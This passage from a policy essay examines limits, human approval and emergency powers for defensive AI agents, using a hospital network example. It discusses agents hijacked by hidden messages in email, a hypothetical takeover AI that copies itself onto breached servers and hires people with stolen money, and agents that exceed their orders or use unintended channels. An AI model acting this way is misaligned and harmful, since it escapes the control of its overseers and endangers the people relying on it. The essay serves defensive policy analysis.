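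Reviewers make better decisions when they get fewer requests. A manager with 100 minutes a day for approvals can spend 30 seconds on each of 200 requests or ten minutes on each of ten. The hospital's rule keeps the number of requests low, because the agent handles small actions alone and would rarely ask to shut down the network.

But the manager may then have little practice, and may know only what is reported by the agent or by an attacker who has hijacked it. The hospital could reduce this danger by giving the manager a second source of information, such as a monitor from another supplier or a call to the affected ward, and by holding drills. It should also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers, and the agent shouldn't be allowed to treat silence or an automatic reply as permission.

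AI Now's criticism is therefore convincing for agents that ask people to approve a constant stream of actions. It is weaker for rare decisions where the reviewer has time and independent evidence, but many organisations won't provide either unless somebody makes them.

### Attackers don't need permission

Chismon begins the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, by quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker mainly needs to know whether an attack will work and how to avoid detection, but a defender also has to persuade the people who run the business that a protective measure won't damage it.

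As ITPro reports, Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth", because attacks that use AI will grow while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up. He wants defenders to work on the constraints instead of imitating attackers. For example, AI could analyse a hospital's traffic logs to find every route that outside users connect through. The hospital could then close the other routes automatically, knowing that it wouldn't cut off a clinic.

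*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes a legal version of the same problem for AI powerful enough to take over the world. An attacking AI could copy itself onto any server it broke into and hire people with stolen money. A defending AI has to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does, so it could lose even if it were perfectly aligned.

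How much a defensive AI may lawfully do depends on who runs it. A security company's AI could protect a hospital's own computers but could do little on anyone else's. A police AI could do more, but only after a crime and only within its country, so it couldn't stop an AI that gained power by legal means such as persuasion. An army's AI could act abroad, but doing so could start a war.

The law also helps defenders. Otto and SammyDMartin note that a lawful AI may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. For instance, the hospital can ask its internet provider to block an attack, and the police can seize the server behind it. Krell adds that attackers face constraints too, since an agent that scans the wrong target may lead the police to its owner. This applies to criminals, but much less to hackers who work for a foreign state or to a runaway AI with no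 owner to arrest.

Governments could loosen the rules for defenders, but Otto and SammyDMartin recognise that looser rules could themselves be a threat. If a defending AI could lawfully enter any computer it suspected of taking part in an attack, it would have legal access to almost every computer in the country, which is the kind of access premise 3 requires.

### Agents that exceed their orders

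In October 2026 three American agencies published advice on what to do when an agent breaks its limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to those that deploy them. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI, because an executive order told agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

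Several of the practices would have helped that July. Operators should give agents clear limits, keep them from communicating through unintended channels and assume that they will often find and exploit weaknesses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that after an incident, people should verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Before restarting the agents, operators should also confirm that their improved controls would have caught the incident.

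The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If a malicious email tricks the agent, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the result is not primarily a control incident. In the hospital, an agent that shut down the network on its own initiative would have caused a control incident, while one that obeyed an attacker's hidden message would have been part of an ordinary cyberattack. The staff may not know which has happened during the first hour.

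Under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Parnes (2026) is therefore a little harsh in arguing, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. But victims can't insist on either measure as long as the practices are voluntary.

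The practices also leave the most important decision to the company. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that training, testing or deployment should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Those leaders may be satisfied too soon, because in the dangerous valley a deployment is worthwhile for the developer but not for society. The agencies also recommend independent auditors, who could correct this if they had enough access and if someone other than the developer could act on their findings. METR had only limited access when it investigated OpenAI.

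### Who gets the new model first?

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given selected defenders early access to their strongest cyber models. As a general policy, this works only if the owners of vulnerable systems use the head start to fix them.

A small hospital may have nobody who could use such a model. Early access is therefore most valuable for the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software and medical equipment, because one repair protects thousands of users. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises deploying agents gradually, beginning with "tightly bounded pilots". Early access conflicts with this advice, but a defender can partly avoid the conflict by using a new model to search for flaws immediately and waiting much longer before letting it act on live systems.

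RUSI expects that many British organisations will have to use the leading AI companies' tools in the short term, but sees how to avoid depending on them as the long-term question for government, defence and critical infrastructure. Using several suppliers would help. Health authorities, for example, could arrange for neighbouring hospitals to use different ones, so that if a faulty agent shut down one hospital, its ambulances could go to the next. Published criteria for early access, with a right of appeal, would also make it harder for a company or government to reward its friends.

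### Lifting the limits in an emergency

During a wave of attacks on hospitals, a health minister would be under great pressure to let agents shut down networks without asking. This could be the right decision. If the chance that an alarm is real rises from 5% to 30%, it passes the 17% threshold in the example, and shutting down immediately would be expected to do less harm than waiting an hour.

But the minister would lift the limit for every hospital at once. If 200 of them run the same agent, one faulty detection rule could shut down all 200. An attacker who knew this might launch many noisy, harmless attacks to get the limit lifted, then trick the agents into doing the real damage. A safer emergency rule would let agents act alone in, say, one in ten of each region's hospitals and require an official's approval to act in more.

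Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, even if researchers had solved alignment. Stix and colleagues therefore want emergency plans and rules on acceptable deployment to be ready beforehand. A minister with a prepared plan could widen the agents' powers by a fixed amount instead of inventing new powers during the attack.

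The simplest way to take back emergency powers is to give them an expiry date. In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. An agent's emergency permissions could likewise stop working unless somebody renewed them. The NCSC recommends using temporary log-in credentials and withdrawing extra access once a task is complete.

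However, renewal can become a habit. The US Patriot Act of 2001 included 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The NSA used one of the other two to collect telephone records in bulk, and Congress kept renewing that provision until it lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is more useful if those seeking renewal have to show what the powers achieved.

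### What the law requires in December 2026

Few of these limits are compulsory. The table covers general law in the United States, Britain and the EU, but a contract or a regulator's order may set stricter limits for a particular organisation.

| Limit | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Least necessary access | Mostly voluntary, but American hospitals must control which people and programs can open electronic patient records |
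| Advance approval only for reversible actions | Voluntary |
| Human decision on actions with wide effects | Voluntary in cyber defence |
| Several suppliers | Mostly voluntary, but EU financial firms must assess their dependence on single technology suppliers |
| Outside audit | Voluntary under the American practices |
| Expiry dates | Binding where an emergency law includes one |
| Early access | Decided by AI companies, sometimes together with the US government |

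The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the requirement may not cover many defensive AI systems. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It counts "safety components" of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude tools used only for cybersecurity from that category.

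More of the binding law applies to the companies that develop the models. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its voluntary Code of Practice lists loss of control among these risks. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Neither law specifies which actions a hospital's AI agent may take without human approval.

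The firmest limit on a defensive AI's operator comes from computer-crime laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. These laws generally forbid breaking into other people's machines, even to stop an attack, but they would not restrain a government that gave its own agencies permission.

Voluntary advice can also acquire some legal force through the courts. National Law Review expects the American practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and expects their definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If a hospital ignored such advice and its agent then shut down the network over a false alarm, the hospital might have to justify its decision in court.
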